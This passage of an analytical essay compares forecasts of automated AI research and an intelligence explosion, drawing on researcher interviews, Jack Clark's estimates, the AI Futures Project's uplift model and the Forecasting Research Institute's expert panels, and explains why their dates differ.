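Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the 25 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with ideas, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought that telling good ideas from bad ones was harder than producing them.

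Most company researchers saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. University researchers had more varied views, and several saw major obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. One PhD student argued that nobody can tell in advance which idea will change the field, so it is hard to train AI to find one. The exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work and a company researcher who expected change to be gradual.

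Participants offered several explanations for the difference. Company researchers had watched objections to AI progress fail year after year. They also discussed self-improvement regularly, and their leaders encouraged it, whereas academics said that raising the subject could make them look like cranks. People who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies, and those companies need to impress investors.

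Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed, and only 14% took part. They found participants through literature searches, workshops and personal recommendations, and sought out dissenters. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. The interviews also didn't produce an estimate of how much faster progress would become.

### An AI that builds its successor

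In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark (2026) put the chance of AI research with no human involvement at 30% by the end of 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but says he based the forecast mainly on public information.

Clark described the event both as an AI that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor" and as a leading model able to train one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a third description, in which a person tells an AI to make a better version of itself and it does so unaided. None of these specifies how much better the successor would be or how long the work would take, so all three could come true without any acceleration. However, Clark told Axios he expected progress to speed up further.

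His main argument is that AI advances mostly through engineering, in which researchers make a system larger, find what breaks, fix it and repeat. Current AI can do much of this, so he thinks it could push itself forward without radical new ideas, though more slowly. He gives 2027 a lower chance because some creativity is probably necessary and AI hasn't yet shown much of it. He concedes, against his own view, that AlphaGo's "Move 37", a Go move that surprised experts ten years ago, is still the standard example of machine insight, and nothing more impressive has replaced it. If nothing has happened by the end of 2028, he thinks this will reveal a fundamental weakness in present methods.

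Clark also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, whose 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and prominent academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They write that "tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, and that even full automation within the next few years should be taken seriously. They give no probability for an intelligence explosion, which may be one reason such a varied group could agree on the text.

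### Dates for an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The next quarterly update made the group's dates slightly earlier again.

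That update includes a simple model based on uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months remaining = D × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

D is the time it takes for the quantity (uplift − 1) to double. Kokotajlo's estimates are a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. On these estimates, uplift would reach the target in about 21 months, or roughly spring 2028. The table shows how the result changes with the present uplift and the doubling time.

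| Present uplift | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 months | 33 months |
| 2 | 15 months | 21 months |
| 4 | 9 months | 13 months |

The 3.5-month doubling time is based on surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Those answers imply a doubling time of about two months, but the AI Futures Project lengthened it because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date. The two uplift figures are also not fully comparable, because 1.25 is a median for heavy users of Claude Code and 4 is an average from a later survey.

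The group got similar dates by extrapolating AI companies' revenue and METR's time horizons, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for more confidence. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views.

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the full model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

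An automated coder would not by itself be an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project separately forecasts how long it would then take to reach AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In its model, a company must now train a new AI before it can benefit from better software, which makes this step somewhat slower and a very sudden jump less likely. Ord's generation time measures this delay. Halstead also sets a minimum of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for steps that must happen one after another. Lifland shortens the AI Futures Project's estimates because its model leaves out AI that speeds up chip design and production.

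### FRI's expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and forecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

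The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Over the previous nine months, both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact.

These dates are far later than Clark's or Kokotajlo's, partly because they are for a more demanding milestone. An AI could automate AI research and still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant. But if AI research were fully automated in 2028 and AGI took until 2050, AI would have spent 22 years improving its own software without becoming able to do ordinary office work. So most of the panel seems to expect automation to come later than Clark does, or to lead to much slower progress than an intelligence explosion.

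*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same panel, found that most forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, and a median shows neither.

### Why the answers differ

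The forecasts describe different events, so they conflict less than the numbers suggest.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in METR's pilot | 2025 | Six years of progress within two years, before 2029 | 20% |
| Superforecasters in METR's pilot | 2025 | The same | 8% |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI trains its own successor by the end of 2028 | About 60% |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
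| Halstead | Mid-2026 | Automated coder by January 2030 | 60% |
| Experts on FRI's panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median of 2050 |

Researchers use "intelligence explosion" to mean different things. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time, while Chan's group describes an explosion in which years of progress happen in months. Somebody could reasonably expect the explosion Chan's group describes and think Cunningham's version is impossible.

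Small changes in wording can also move answers by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, although the two milestones sound similar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists these framing effects among the known biases of expert surveys, along with the likely overrepresentation of people optimistic about AI.

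FRI's panel had a related problem. FRI asked what percentage of panelists would say in December 2030 that each of three scenarios, slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, best matched reality. It had presented the answers as probabilities, but someone certain that exactly 30% would choose the slow scenario had to answer 30%, even if they were certain that most would choose another.

Part of the disagreement is about bottlenecks. Clark thinks engineering can produce most of the progress, while many of the academics think original ideas are the hard part. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model but make different assumptions about how fast AI improves in "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run. Lifland sets this parameter to 2.3 and Kokotajlo sets it to 3. In an earlier comparison by the AI Futures Project, one forecaster traced much of their disagreement over dates to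 intuition. Kokotajlo's intuition was that extrapolating from coding agents led to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028. The evidence on experiments and computing power is too weak to show which of them is right.

Company staff also know things that outsiders don't. Field and colleagues got a clear view from 20 people on whether companies would release their best research models. Half expected companies to keep them to themselves, which would widen the gap in information, and only a fifth expected a public release. But company staff may also gain from high expectations, and their knowledge doesn't always persuade outsiders who study the field closely. For instance, Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6%.

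### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament described by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made predictions over four months (FRI, 2025). AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. One surprise proves little, since an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 such forecasts. But FRI's later panel seems to have erred in the same direction. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent test results suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

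People who follow AI closely have also underestimated its progress. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), a METR researcher wrote that software engineering forecasts for 2026, made on 14 January, already seemed "much too conservative" a month later.

The AI Futures Project's best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027. The group estimates that progress has been 70–90% as fast as the scenario predicted. It also thinks it overestimated how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began. The group had expected China to consolidate its AI companies' projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened.

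The group's dates have moved in both directions. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), improvements to the model delayed its median date for full coding automation by three to five years, a bigger change than any new evidence had caused. A few months later, Kokotajlo moved his own date about a year and a half earlier. A forecast to the nearest quarter is much too precise when changing a model's structure moves the answer by years.

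These checks all concern dates and test scores, while the threefold question in METR's pilot concerns acceleration. That question is still open, but later measurements suggest that the experts' 20% may have been too low. Together, the 90% speed-up that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 and the twofold one that METR later found inside Anthropic would make the present pace about 3.8 times the earlier one, or 2.5 times at the bottom of METR's range. The comparison is very rough because the index doesn't directly measure effective compute, Epoch's earlier period doesn't match 2018–2024, and one company may be ahead of the rest. The faster pace would also have to last for about two years.

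### Opinion as evidence

METR's conditional questions are probably the most useful part of these surveys, because they identify a test that could settle a disagreement. If AI could complete month-long research projects, the superforecasters' forecasts would move close to the experts', so evaluators have good reason to build tests of that length. Interviews can also reveal what companies haven't measured or published, such as how their own researchers think AI should be speeding them up.

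Combining opinions can't replace those measurements, especially when forecasters rely on the same evidence. Clark, the AI Futures Project and several of the interviewed researchers all cite METR's time horizons. If those horizons overstate how much AI helps with real research, all of their forecasts will be too fast, and averaging them won't remove the error.

A date for automation also doesn't determine how fast technology would change afterward. Two people could both expect AI to build its own successor in 2028, but one might expect the next generation to take a month and the other a year. None of these surveys included a question about how long each successive generation would take, or how much better it would be than the last.
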